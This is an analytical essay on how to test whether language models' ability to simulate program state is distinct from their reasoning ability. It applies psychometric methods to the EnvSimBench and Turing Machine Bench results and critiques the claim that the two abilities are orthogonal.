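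Tests that are too easy or too hard cause a similar problem, known as ceiling and floor effects. Suppose four models get each transition right with probability 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. On a test of single transitions, they score 90% to 99%, close together near the top. On a test that requires a hundred correct transitions in a row, they score about 0.003%, 0.6%, 5% and 37% if errors are independent, so the first three are hard to tell apart. Item length can therefore make the same ability look nearly universal or nearly absent.

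Rankings are also less reliable when scores are close together. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 models judge the quality of other models' answers. Their scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on one test and 60.4 on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the first and nineteenth on the second. The two tests probably measure somewhat different things, but when 21 models score this closely on one of them, small differences in score also change a model's rank by many places, which could make the abilities look more separate than they are.

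### Tests that share a name, and tests that share a format

Psychologists have already worked through many of these problems. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) require that different tests of a proposed new trait agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). A test can therefore fail by correlating too strongly with tests of a trait it was meant to differ from.

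Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising people's moods) correlated with each other at 0.28 on average. They correlated more strongly with parts of an ordinary intelligence test, at 0.33 when the kind of task was different and 0.42 when it was the same. Scores on the social test therefore reflected ordinary intelligence at least as much as anything social.

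The 0.42 illustrates their other main point, that every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. For simulation, that could mean asking models either to choose the next state from four options or to write it out in full, and setting reasoning problems in both formats as well. These correlations are invented:

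| Pair of tests | If the abilities are separate | If format is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (options) and simulation (written) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning (options) and reasoning (written) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Simulation (options) and reasoning (options) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simulation (written) and reasoning (written) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simulation (written) and reasoning (options) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Simulation (options) and reasoning (written) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

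A researcher who compares a written simulation test with a multiple-choice reasoning test such as GPQA sees only the 0.4 in the fifth row, which would be the same in both cases.

Format does seem to matter this much for language models. Desai and colleagues compared correlations between dozens of benchmarks and found that sharing a format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked by exact match, and free answers graded by another model.

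The same study shows how hard it is to establish that one capability is separate from another. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted which questions each model would get right, first assuming that the model had one ability for both benchmarks and then assuming a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011. For two reasoning benchmarks, the improvement was 0.016. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks are no more distinct from knowledge benchmarks than they are from each other.

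The method can detect separate abilities. Modeling them separately improved predictions by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. If simulation is separate from reasoning, pairing a simulation test with a reasoning test should also give a larger gain than pairing two simulation tests.

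The analyses by Desai and colleagues do not remove the general factor, and they suggest doing so in future work. That is what specific variance calls for. The basic tool is partial correlation, which estimates how two scores would correlate among models that were equal on some third quantity. For tests 1 and 2 and a general score g,

r₁₂.g = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)).

Suppose two simulation tests each correlate at 0.7 with the general score. If that score were all they had in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the partial correlation would be zero. If they instead correlate with each other at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.21/0.51, or about 0.41, so the tests share something that the general score does not cover.

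This is why one simulation test is not enough. If the general score explains half of the test's variance, the other half could come from a simulation ability, a quirk of the format or noise. Two tests in different formats, given in separate runs, are unlikely to share noise or a format quirk. The general score also has to be accurate, because some of the general ability it misses will look like a simulation ability. In the example with no specific variance, a general score that correlates at 0.9 with the true factor leaves a false partial correlation of about 0.15 between the two tests.

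The same formula can remove the effect of release date. If simulation and reasoning scores correlate at 0.75, and each correlates at 0.8 with release date, their partial correlation is only about 0.31.

### Dissociations, and how they mislead

Much of the debate rests on individual models instead of correlations. Neuropsychologists have argued from individual cases since the nineteenth century, because brain injuries sometimes destroy one ability and leave another intact. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains the logic with two patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not form new long-term memories. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally.

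One patient who does well on one task and badly on another shows a single dissociation. HM and KF together show a double dissociation, in which each patient fails where the other succeeds. KF surprised researchers more, because the leading theory held that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a case was theoretically impossible.

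The standard objection to a single dissociation is that one task may simply be harder than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would conclude that the brain has separate systems for the two.

Language models can produce the same illusion because errors compound over longer tasks. A model that always chooses the right step and carries out 99% of steps correctly would complete 82% of 20-step reasoning problems but only 13% of 200-step simulations. It would seem good at reasoning and bad at simulation, even though its accuracy per step is the same in both.

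Double dissociations are harder to explain by damage to a single mental resource, but this depends on how they are defined. Suppose one task stays easy until a patient has lost most of the resource, then becomes impossible, while another gets steadily harder. A mildly injured patient might score 90 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a badly injured one 10 and 30. Each patient is better at a different task, but the badly injured patient is worse at both, and damage to the one resource explains all four scores. Shallice's solution, as Davies explains, is to compare patients within each task, requiring that one patient score higher than the other on one task and lower on the other task.

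Models G and E in the invented table pass this stricter test, because G reasons better (80 against 60) and E simulates better (45 against 25). If those scores were exact, no single ability that helps with both tasks could produce them. But the two abilities could still be strongly correlated. If they correlate at 0.8 and follow a bell curve, about one pair of models in five will cross like this. Seven models make 21 pairs, so a researcher who looked for a crossing would probably find several.

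Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) argue in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that judging a dissociation requires knowing how strongly the tests correlate. They imagine two people who each take two tests. Fred scores fairly close to average on both, and Charlie has extreme scores on both. Charlie is the unusual one if the tests are unrelated. If the tests correlate at 0.9, Fred is the unusual one, because his two scores don't fit together as expected, while Charlie's do.

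A similar calculation shows how easily chance produces a strong reasoner that simulates badly. If both scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the tests correlate at 0.8, about 6% of models will score at least 1 higher on reasoning than on simulation. The chance of finding at least one such model among seven is about one in three, and it rises to nearly two in three if noise lowers the observed correlation to 0.59. A modest gap between two reliable, closely correlated tests can therefore be more informative than a large gap between two weakly related ones.

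Double dissociations have drawn stronger criticism. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (1998, reprinted 2022), Juola and Plunkett describe a single-mechanism neural network that still showed apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of an ordinary bell curve. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* damages the parts of a simple electrical system one by one and argues that double dissociations usually would not reveal the actual modules.

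Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They propose looking instead for a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The invented table contains one, because reasoning and simulation both rise from A to E, but from E to G reasoning rises while simulation falls.

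The same two psychologists restarted the debate with an editorial in *Cortex*, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). A reply, *Beyond Existence* by Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), shows that a reversed association rules out a single process if performance on each task always improves or always worsens as that process gets stronger, but does not show that two processes are independent. In their counterexample, performance on a task is p₁ + p₂, and the first process completely determines the second, with p₂ = −p₁². As p₁ increases, performance on this task rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, while performance on a task that always improves with p₁ keeps rising.

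Davies thinks critics hold dissociations to the wrong standard. Dissociations never prove that a mind has separate parts, but neither does any other evidence in psychology. They can still make one theory more plausible than another, as KF's case did because the leading theory implied it couldn't happen. It seems fairest to treat dissociations in language models the same way. If solving long reasoning problems requires accurate execution, then a model that solves them reliably but fails at simulations of the same length is the equivalent of KF. A model that simulates well but reasons badly would be less surprising, because it might execute steps accurately without knowing which steps to take.

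Evidence from one model would still not settle the question for other models. Psychologists could learn about human memory from the patients HM and KF because, Davies notes, the field assumes that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. Two companies' models may be built similarly and still have learned to do a task in different ways.

### Changing one ability and not the other

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, which is about human mental processes, describes two processes as separately modifiable when one intervention changes process A but not B, and another changes B but not A. For a language model, the interventions could be extra training on simulation and extra training on competition mathematics. Separate modifiability is easier to test in models than in people because AI researchers can damage or retrain a model whenever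 they like, while neuropsychologists have to wait for injuries.

Damage usually means ablation, which is switching off part of the network. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ablates components and compares the resulting errors with types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switches off one component at a time to see whether a model's comprehension and writing are impaired separately. Some components matter more than others for everything a model does, so the study controls for how far each ablation shifts the model's next-word predictions. It still withdraws two of its statistics. One was meant to show how closely the two kinds of damage went together, but it turned out to reflect a term that both scores contained.

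Showing that training one ability left the other unchanged takes many test problems. A year's AIME has only 30, and a model that solves 60% of them in one run has a 95% interval from about 42% to 75%. If its score is the same after simulation training, its reasoning could still have become noticeably better or worse. To show that nothing important changed, a researcher has to choose the smallest change that would matter, then test the model on enough problems to rule out a change that large. Training also teaches a model the format of its training data, so any improvement in simulation needs to show up on a test with a different format.

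### What a sound test would look like

A study of how simulation relates to reasoning should include at least 50 models, weak and strong, from as many families as possible. It should report the correlation both across all the models and among models of similar strength, because someone choosing among the best five models needs the second figure.

Each model should take every test in the same setting, including thinking mode and the amount of text it may write before answering. An AIME score from thinking mode and a simulation score from non-thinking mode are in effect scores for two different models. Smaller differences, such as whether the prompt includes worked examples, may also matter. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results that used worked examples. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25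 on four that required free-form answers to match exactly. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets. EnvSimBench also scores by exact match, so its rankings may be similarly sensitive to such differences.

A study should include at least two simulation tests and two reasoning tests, with each ability tested in more than one format, and enough other benchmarks to estimate the general factor. This need not be very expensive, because Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores on 56 benchmarks. The developer of a new simulation test could run it on some of the same models and compare the results.

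Every simulation item needs to be answerable from its prompt. If 40% of items depend on a clock reading that isn't in the prompt, a perfect simulator scores 60%, and the differences between models shrink while much of the noise remains. A researcher can check for such items by giving a program only the information in the prompt and testing whether it always produces the expected answer. Items should also range from one transition to hundreds, so that scores differ among weak models and among strong ones. Each model should take the tests more than once so that the researcher can estimate the tests' reliability.

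Finally, the researchers should state in advance which results would count for or against each claim, and report an interval with every correlation. Suppose 60 unrelated models gave a correlation of 0.70 between simulation and reasoning, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.81, and two simulation tests in different formats had a partial correlation of 0.40 after removing the general factor, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.60. The claim of zero correlation would then be false, and the claim of specific variance would probably be true. Testing separate modifiability would still require a training experiment.

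## The experiment behind the claim that simulation is separate from reasoning

Liu and colleagues released EnvSimBench in May 2026 and revised the paper that October. They mainly wanted to find out whether language models can replace hand-built environments in agent training. The word "orthogonal" comes from their brief comment on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model scored lowest of the seven they tested at predicting states, although they describe it as competitive on reasoning benchmarks. Their comment depends on several assumptions, and readers can check most of them against the paper's own results.

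### What the models had to do

The items come from EnvScaler, a collection of 191 synthetic software environments. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent in each environment for up to thirty steps, while a Python program carried out its tool calls and recorded the state before and after each one. Liu and colleagues then selected 400 of these steps from 167 environments.

Each item is a single transition. The prompt contains the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's code, and the model has to predict the reply and every change to the state. Feedback Match is the share of items on which the reply is exactly right. Config Match, named after "configuration", the paper's term for the state, is the share on which the complete next state is exactly right. The recorded Python results are the answer key, so no person or other model has to judge the answers.

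In 100 of the items, the state stays the same because the call either fails or succeeds without changing anything. In the other 300, the call changes between one and twelve fields, which are individual entries in the state, such as a task's status.

All seven models ran in non-thinking mode for the main comparison. When nothing changed, they were almost perfect, with Config Match of 99% or 100%. These are their scores on the 300 items where something did change, along with Config Match from a later run in thinking mode:

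| Model | Feedback Match, non-thinking | Config Match, non-thinking | Config Match, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |

The paper's overall Config Match scores are higher, ranging from 32.5% to 42.3%, because they include the items where nothing changes. A program that always answered "no change" would score 25% overall, so the 300 items where something does change are more informative.

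Claude's Feedback Match is low mostly because of formatting. When the environment returns a structured record containing the error "Security not found", Claude often outputs only those three words, which fails an exact comparison. MiniMax does much the same.

### How accuracy falls as more fields change

Liu and colleagues describe a "state change cliff", a threshold beyond which the models stop tracking changes and often report none. This table gives the non-thinking results by number of changed fields. The last column shows the results expected if a model had a 60% chance of getting each field right and its errors were independent.

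| Changed fields | Lowest and highest Config Match | Average of the seven models | 0.6 to the power of the number of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 23% | 36% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 30% | 22% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 21% | 13% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 5% | 5% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 20% | under 3% |

Up to six fields, the averages scatter around the curve for independent errors, so most of the fall could come from errors compounding across fields. Compounding doesn't explain why five fields are so much harder than four, or why the scores recover at seven.

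The recovery comes from items whose changes are repetitive. One call blocks a property's calendar for ten consecutive days, which changes ten fields, but each change is the same entry under the next date. Another overwrites every field of a reservation with values copied directly from the call. Liu and colleagues found that all 15 items in the hardest group that at least one model got right were of this kind. They conclude that the number of changed fields mixes two kinds of difficulty, which a future version should separate. They also warn that some of the top groups contain only four to six items, so one answer moves the score by about 20 points.

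### An item that no model could get right

The call verify_otp checks a one-time passcode, the kind a bank sends by text. In the item that Liu and colleagues examine most closely, it changes five fields: a flag for whether the user is verified, the time of the last verification, a record of attempts, a flag for whether the code has been used, and a session entry.

DeepSeek-V3.2 got the reply exactly right but updated only the last three fields. It missed the change to the verified flag, which is arguably the point of the operation. GPT-5.4 wrote a reply but predicted no changes to the state.

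Qwen3.5-397B found all five fields. For the verification time, it predicted 1774167900.0, in seconds since the start of 1970, but the recorded value was 1774167865.92. Because of this 34-second error, it scored zero on Config Match, the same as GPT-5.4.

The recorded value is whatever the clock read when the Python program ran. The prompt did not include that reading, so a perfect simulator would also have failed.

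Qwen's answer to this item is still clearly better than DeepSeek's, but Config Match doesn't capture the difference. Putting the clock reading in the prompt or leaving that one field out of the scoring would have been an easy fix.

### The argument, step by step

Liu and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but to get from DeepSeek-V3.2's score to a general statement about simulation, one needs something like these premises:

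1. DeepSeek-V3.2 is strong at reasoning.
2. It is weaker than the other models at simulation.
3. Its reasoning and simulation scores come from comparable conditions.
4. Config Match measures simulation ability.
5. One such model shows how the two abilities are related in models generally.

### Is DeepSeek-V3.2 a strong reasoner?

The paper says that it "scores competitively on standard reasoning benchmarks" and gives no scores. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), does give some, all from thinking mode:

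| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 91.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 78.3 | 77.7 |

By these figures DeepSeek-V3.2 is competitive, coming third of five on AIME and fourth on GPQA Diamond. But EnvSimBench tested newer versions of the other four models in this table (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7). DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and is probably the oldest of the seven models in EnvSimBench. If the newer versions reason better, it may be one of the weaker reasoners in the group. Its last place on Config Match would then fit a positive correlation between reasoning and simulation.

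A bigger problem is that DeepSeek-V3.2 could not think before answering in the main comparison, and its reasoning scores are much lower without thinking. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a page that relays scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives it 59% on AIME 2025 and 75.1% on GPQA Diamond. The page doesn't label the mode, but it was probably non-thinking, because Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* treats the model's reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately, and a gap of 34 points on AIME is hard to explain any other way. If so, the model that scored 10.0% on Config Match solves about three-fifths of AIME problems, and nobody has compared its score with those of the other six models in the same mode.

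Some skills decline less without thinking. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 72.1 without thinking and 73.1 with it. This gives Liu and colleagues some support, since repairing software also requires understanding what code does. But an agent on that test can run the code and see what happens, which EnvSimBench doesn't allow.

### How firm is the low score?

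When the models answer without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 does perform worse than the others, at least on these items. It got 30 of the 300 changing items right, and the next-lowest model, Claude, got 52. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a gap of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 13. The other six models average 21.6%, more than twice DeepSeek's 10%.

Liu and colleagues also built a larger set of 1,300 items, with 100 at each number of changed fields from zero to twelve. Averaged over the 1,200 items where something changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 8.1%, and the others score between 15.3% and 19.3%. At one changed field, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 53% (interval 43% to 63%) and Gemini scores 81% (interval 72% to 88%). The original result was therefore not due to the particular 300 items they chose.

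DeepSeek-V3.2's result on the larger set's hundred items with three changed fields looks odd, because it got every reply right but no states. On the original set it got 24% of states right at three fields, and a model with that success rate would almost never score zero out of a hundred. The items don't seem to have been much harder, since the other six models scored 23% to 30% on them, only slightly below their earlier results. Getting every reply right and every state wrong looks more like a single repeated error, such as always leaving out the same sort of field or writing it in the wrong form. Still, these items don't account for DeepSeek's whole deficit, because without them it scores 8.8%, while the other models score between 14.2% and 18.4%.

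The paper also doesn't report whether the models used thinking on the larger set, and the scores suggest different answers for the two models. Claude's Feedback Match there is between 50% and 80% at every number of changed fields, closer to its score with thinking (60.7%) than without (12.0%). But if the larger set had the same mix of easy and hard items as the original, DeepSeek's Config Match would be about 9%, close to its 10.0% without thinking and less than half its 19.0% with thinking.

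If thinking was off, the larger set repeats a comparison we already had. If thinking was on, a strong reasoner simulates badly in the same mode in which it reasons well, which would be the paper's best evidence for a gap between the two abilities.

### What happens when the models can think

The run that the paper does label as thinking mode gives the fairest comparison, since the published AIME and GPQA scores also come from that mode. DeepSeek-V3.2's Config Match on changing items rises from 10.0% to 19.0%, while the average of the other six models rises from 21.6% to 22.6%, so the gap shrinks from 11.6 points to 3.6. DeepSeek is still last, but it gets 57 items right, only two fewer than Claude.

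The 95% interval around DeepSeek's 19.0% runs from about 15% to 24%. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 5.7 points higher, a gap of 17 items, with a margin of error of 6.6 points if we treat the scores as independent. Both models answered the same 300 items, so an item-by-item comparison could be more precise. In that comparison, the gap would be statistically significant if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 75 items, but the published totals don't show how many such items there were.

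The seven thinking-mode scores are also very close together, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Sampling error on 300 items is about 2.4 points per score, so seven equally good models given separate sets of items would show about as much spread. These models all answered the same items, which removes some of the noise, so there may be small real differences between them. But the test barely separates the models, so it can't show whether the better reasoners are also the better simulators.

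The difference in this example is therefore largely due to whether thinking is turned on. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to be unusually dependent on written working when it predicts states, and its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, had the same trouble in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. This matters to anyone planning to use DeepSeek-V3.2 as a cheap simulator with thinking turned off. It is much weaker as evidence that simulation is separate from reasoning, because DeepSeek had no chance to reason in writing in the main comparison.

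### What Config Match measures

The clock problem in verify_otp is fairly common. Liu and colleagues report that, among items with three or more changes, 23% to 28% of those each model failed contain a field that holds a time or an identifier generated while the software runs. That is up to 58 of the 250 items with that many changes. If none of those values can be worked out from the prompt, a perfect simulator would score at most about 77% on those 250 items.

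This lowers every model's score but falls far short of explaining why the scores are low. GPT-5.4 got 48 of those 250 items right, or 19%. Removing 58 unanswerable items would raise its score to 25%. About three-quarters of the failed items contain no such field.

The count leaves out items with one or two changes, where timestamps may matter more. In one of the environments, for example, marking a task as completed changes two fields, its status and its completion time, so a model that gets the status right still fails on the time. Many simple updates in real software also record when they happened. This might be why the average falls from 60% at one changed field to 23% at two and then rises to 30% at three, though nobody has published the breakdown that would confirm it.

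Other failures don't involve the clock. In that same completed-task item, the state in the prompt lists the task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed. In another item, the call requests a trend analysis of one Japanese stock, Toyota. DeepSeek analysed Toyota correctly but added an unrequested analysis of Sony.

Every model that the paper describes got a third example wrong. The call submits three wildlife sightings, and the real tool accepts them all. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, though their timestamps are more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for having invalid latitudes, though one was 38.75, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. According to Liu and colleagues, the code contains no such rules, and the models filled in what software of that kind usually does. Something in the prompt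 may also have suggested the latitude error, since three companies' models invented the same one. Claude and MiniMax accepted the sightings but recorded wrong values for them.

Models showed the same habit on a call that returns equipment. Four of them set the item's status to the same plausible value, which appears nowhere in the code. Only GPT-5.4 worked out all four main changes, but it still failed because it could not know the identifier of a new log entry.

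These are failures of simulation in the sense used here. The models had the rules and the state, and predicted something else.

The results for small models give more reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their own simulator from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model not trained to follow instructions, and they also tested the base model itself. It scored 22.5% on items with three to six changes, while the best of the seven large models scored 17.5%. Over all 300 items with changes, it got 67 right, one fewer than GPT-5.4 and more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. It did badly on items with no change, getting the state right on only 51% of them.

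The Qwen3.5 family shows a similar pattern. Without thinking, Config Match on changing items is 15% for the 4-billion-parameter model, about 18% for the 9-billion one, 6% for the 27-billion one and 23% for the largest, which has 397 billion. Overall Feedback Match rises with model size, from 2% to 11%, 63% and 69%.

The 27-billion model predicts states worse than the 4-billion one, though it is surely the better reasoner. This may be only weak evidence for Liu and colleagues, because it would be surprising if a small untrained model were really as good as GPT-5.4 at working out what code does. More likely, Config Match without thinking also depends on habits that have little to do with skill, such as whether a model lists every field or only the important ones. A model trained to give helpful short answers could do worse than a base model that copies out whatever the code mentions. This is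 a guess, but scoring each field separately would test it by showing whether the larger models get fields wrong or leave them out. The paper's one relevant figure is that, on failed items with three or more changes, the models omitted newly created entries 68% to 79% of the time when there were any to create.

If Feedback Match and Config Match both reflect simulation ability, they should agree to some extent, which is the check Campbell and Fiske would make. Across the seven models in non-thinking mode, the correlation between Feedback Match and Config Match on changing items is 0.07. With so few models, the interval is very wide, from about −0.7 to 0.8, and the way Claude and MiniMax format their answers accounts for much of the mismatch. Still, the results don't yet support the idea that a single ability underlies both scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks fourth of seven on Feedback Match, so that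 score alone would not have identified it as a poor simulator.

Other tests of next-state prediction also give much higher scores. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, given just three examples. The slightly newer Sonnet 4.6 got 17.3% on EnvSimBench's changing items without thinking. The environments, answer formats and scoring all differ, so the comparison gives little evidence about which figure is right. Still, it suggests that a low Config Match doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad at simulation in general.

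### Right replies with wrong states

The paper's most worrying result for agent training is that when a model gets the state wrong, its reply is often still correct. This result doesn't depend on the comparison with reasoning. When three fields changed, 72% to 86% of the wrong states from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini came with an exactly correct reply. The agent cannot see the error, so later steps build on it.

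The clock again accounts for part of this, since a missing timestamp rarely shows in the reply. A timestamp that is 34 seconds off might never affect an agent, but a user who remains unverified after passing verification would.

When Claude and MiniMax get the state wrong, they usually get the reply wrong too. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models might therefore be safer in systems that treat mismatched replies as a warning. This seems doubtful for Claude without thinking. Its replies failed to match on 88% of changing items, including many where it had the state right, so a mismatch would be weak evidence that the state was wrong.

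### From one model to models in general

Even if DeepSeek-V3.2 really were an excellent reasoner and a poor simulator, that would be weak evidence that the two abilities are "orthogonal". A group of seven models can easily include one like this by chance, even when the abilities are closely correlated.

The natural analysis would have been to correlate simulation scores with reasoning scores. *SimBench* (2025) does this, although it tests how well language models predict human behaviour, not how well they simulate deterministic systems. Across eight models, its scores correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond and 0.48 with a set of AIME problems. Eight models are too few to say much, and the intervals (about 0.4 to 0.97 and −0.3 to 0.9) overlap heavily, but the results give readers some evidence and show that the estimate depends on the choice of reasoning benchmark.

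The seven models in EnvSimBench would not have supported a much firmer answer. In non-thinking mode, five of them have Config Match scores within two points of each other, and DeepSeek-V3.2 alone accounts for about 71% of the variance, so any correlation with reasoning would mostly reflect that model's reasoning score.

Of the four meanings of "orthogonal", the paper supports only "no guarantee". It doesn't report a correlation, so it can't show that the correlation is zero. It also gives no sign of specific variance, since Feedback Match and Config Match hardly agree even without controlling for general ability. It doesn't test separate modifiability either, because Liu and colleagues measured only simulation in their fine-tuned model.

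Even the weaker claim, that strong reasoning is "no guarantee" of accurate simulation, is better supported by the seven models together than by DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. With thinking on, none of the seven got more than a quarter of the changing items right. Liu and colleagues claim more than this, but there would be little to dispute in the weaker claim.

They don't discuss the missing reasoning scores or the difference in modes. Their stated limitations include the small groups of items and a quality check on their fine-tuned model that used data resembling its training data. They also say that future work should attach error bounds to every figure. For the larger set, they add that equal group sizes don't separate the effect of the number of changes from the effects of tool logic, repetitive updates and clock-dependent values.

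### The best case for a separate ability

The thinking-mode results offer a better argument that simulation is separate from reasoning, though the paper doesn't make it. Thinking appears to raise DeepSeek-V3.2's AIME score from 59% to 93%. If simulation and reasoning draw on the same ability, thinking should also help a great deal with simulation, especially since the task is to read code and follow it. Yet six of the seven models improved by an average of only one point on Config Match. GPT-5.4 got the same number of items right with and without thinking, and MiniMax got one fewer with it.

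This argument compares each model with itself, so it doesn't depend on DeepSeek's rank or on how old the other models are. It also fits the errors in the wildlife and equipment items. A model that assumes what software usually does may keep assuming it however long it thinks, because nothing prompts it to check. Liu and colleagues describe the skill they are looking for as closer to executing a program than to modelling language, so a habit of replacing the actual code with a familiar version would be a specific weakness in that skill.

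DeepSeek-V3.2 counts against this argument, since thinking nearly doubled its score. Also, the other models may have been close to a limit that thinking cannot raise. A model cannot work out a clock reading by thinking, and if the prompt doesn't make clear how to list changes, thinking may not reveal that either. But the unanswerable fields that Liu and colleagues counted are too few to explain a limit as low as 25%, so such a limit would need another cause, either a real inability or a further problem with the scoring.

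Rescoring the existing answers field by field, excluding values that depend on the clock, would do much to distinguish between these explanations. If the six models still gained nothing from thinking, the case for a specific weakness in simulation would be much stronger than it is now, when it rests on DeepSeek-V3.2. The benchmark's code and data are public, so this would take a few days' work and some computing time.

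## Whether simulation scores and reasoning scores rise together across models

Liu and colleagues called simulation orthogonal to reasoning but did not compare the two sets of scores across their seven models. Wu and colleagues made that comparison with a different simulation test. Across all 35 models in their results table, the correlation is about 0.5. They reported a correlation of 0.882, which would suggest that simulation is barely distinct from reasoning, but that figure covers only 12 of the models.

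### Turing Machine Bench

The test, Turing Machine Bench, consists of 100 tag systems like the earlier BAEEC example. Each system has five symbols and deletes two per step. Starting rows have two to nine symbols, and replacements have one to five. Models receive the rules and a worked example, and must write the row after every step, without using code, until the system halts or reaches step 30. Eleven systems halt before step 30. The main score is the pass rate, the share of systems that a model simulates to the end without a mistake.

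The model gets a correct state only at the start and then works from rows it wrote itself, unlike in EnvSimBench. Even a model with no thinking mode works step by step, because it has to write out every row.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 94% of the systems. When Wu and colleagues let it continue on ten selected systems until it failed, it made its first mistake between step 16 and step 683, depending on the system. A 30-step test is probably too short to separate today's leading models, so the pass rates are mainly useful for comparing models of that time.

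For the correlation, Wu and colleagues used these 12 models:

| Model | Pass rate (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 92.0 | 84.0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86 | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 54 | 33.3 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 48.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 39.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 | 13.3 | 45.5 |
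| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 20.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 | 10.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 16.7 | 43.9 |

The reported correlation of 0.882 is between each model's pass rate and its average score on AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Recomputing it from the published scores gives the same number.

Wu and colleagues also report that GPQA scores correlate most closely with the pass rate, followed by AIME, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. They take this as a sign that the correlation is stronger for tests that demand deeper reasoning, but the order only weakly supports that. GPQA comes first even though it depends more on scientific knowledge than AIME does. MATH-500 may come third because most of the models score above 80 on it, which leaves less variation to correlate with the pass rate. With only 12 models, the differences between these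 correlations could also be due to chance.

### The same correlation across all 35 models

Wu and colleagues describe the 12 as "leading" models, but the group includes Qwen2.5-14B, which passed no systems, and leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which had the third-highest pass rate of the 35.

The effect of this choice is easy to check. For each model, take x as its pass rate minus the average pass rate, and y as its reasoning score minus the average reasoning score. The correlation is then

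r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

| Models | Reasoning test | Σxy | Σx² | Σy² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | AIME | 8,711 | 11,709 | 9,062 | 0.85 |
| 12 | GPQA | 5,000 | 11,709 | 2,599 | 0.91 |
| 35 | AIME | 11,256 | 23,292 | 26,220 | 0.46 |
| 35 | GPQA | 9,052 | 23,292 | 9,348 | 0.61 |

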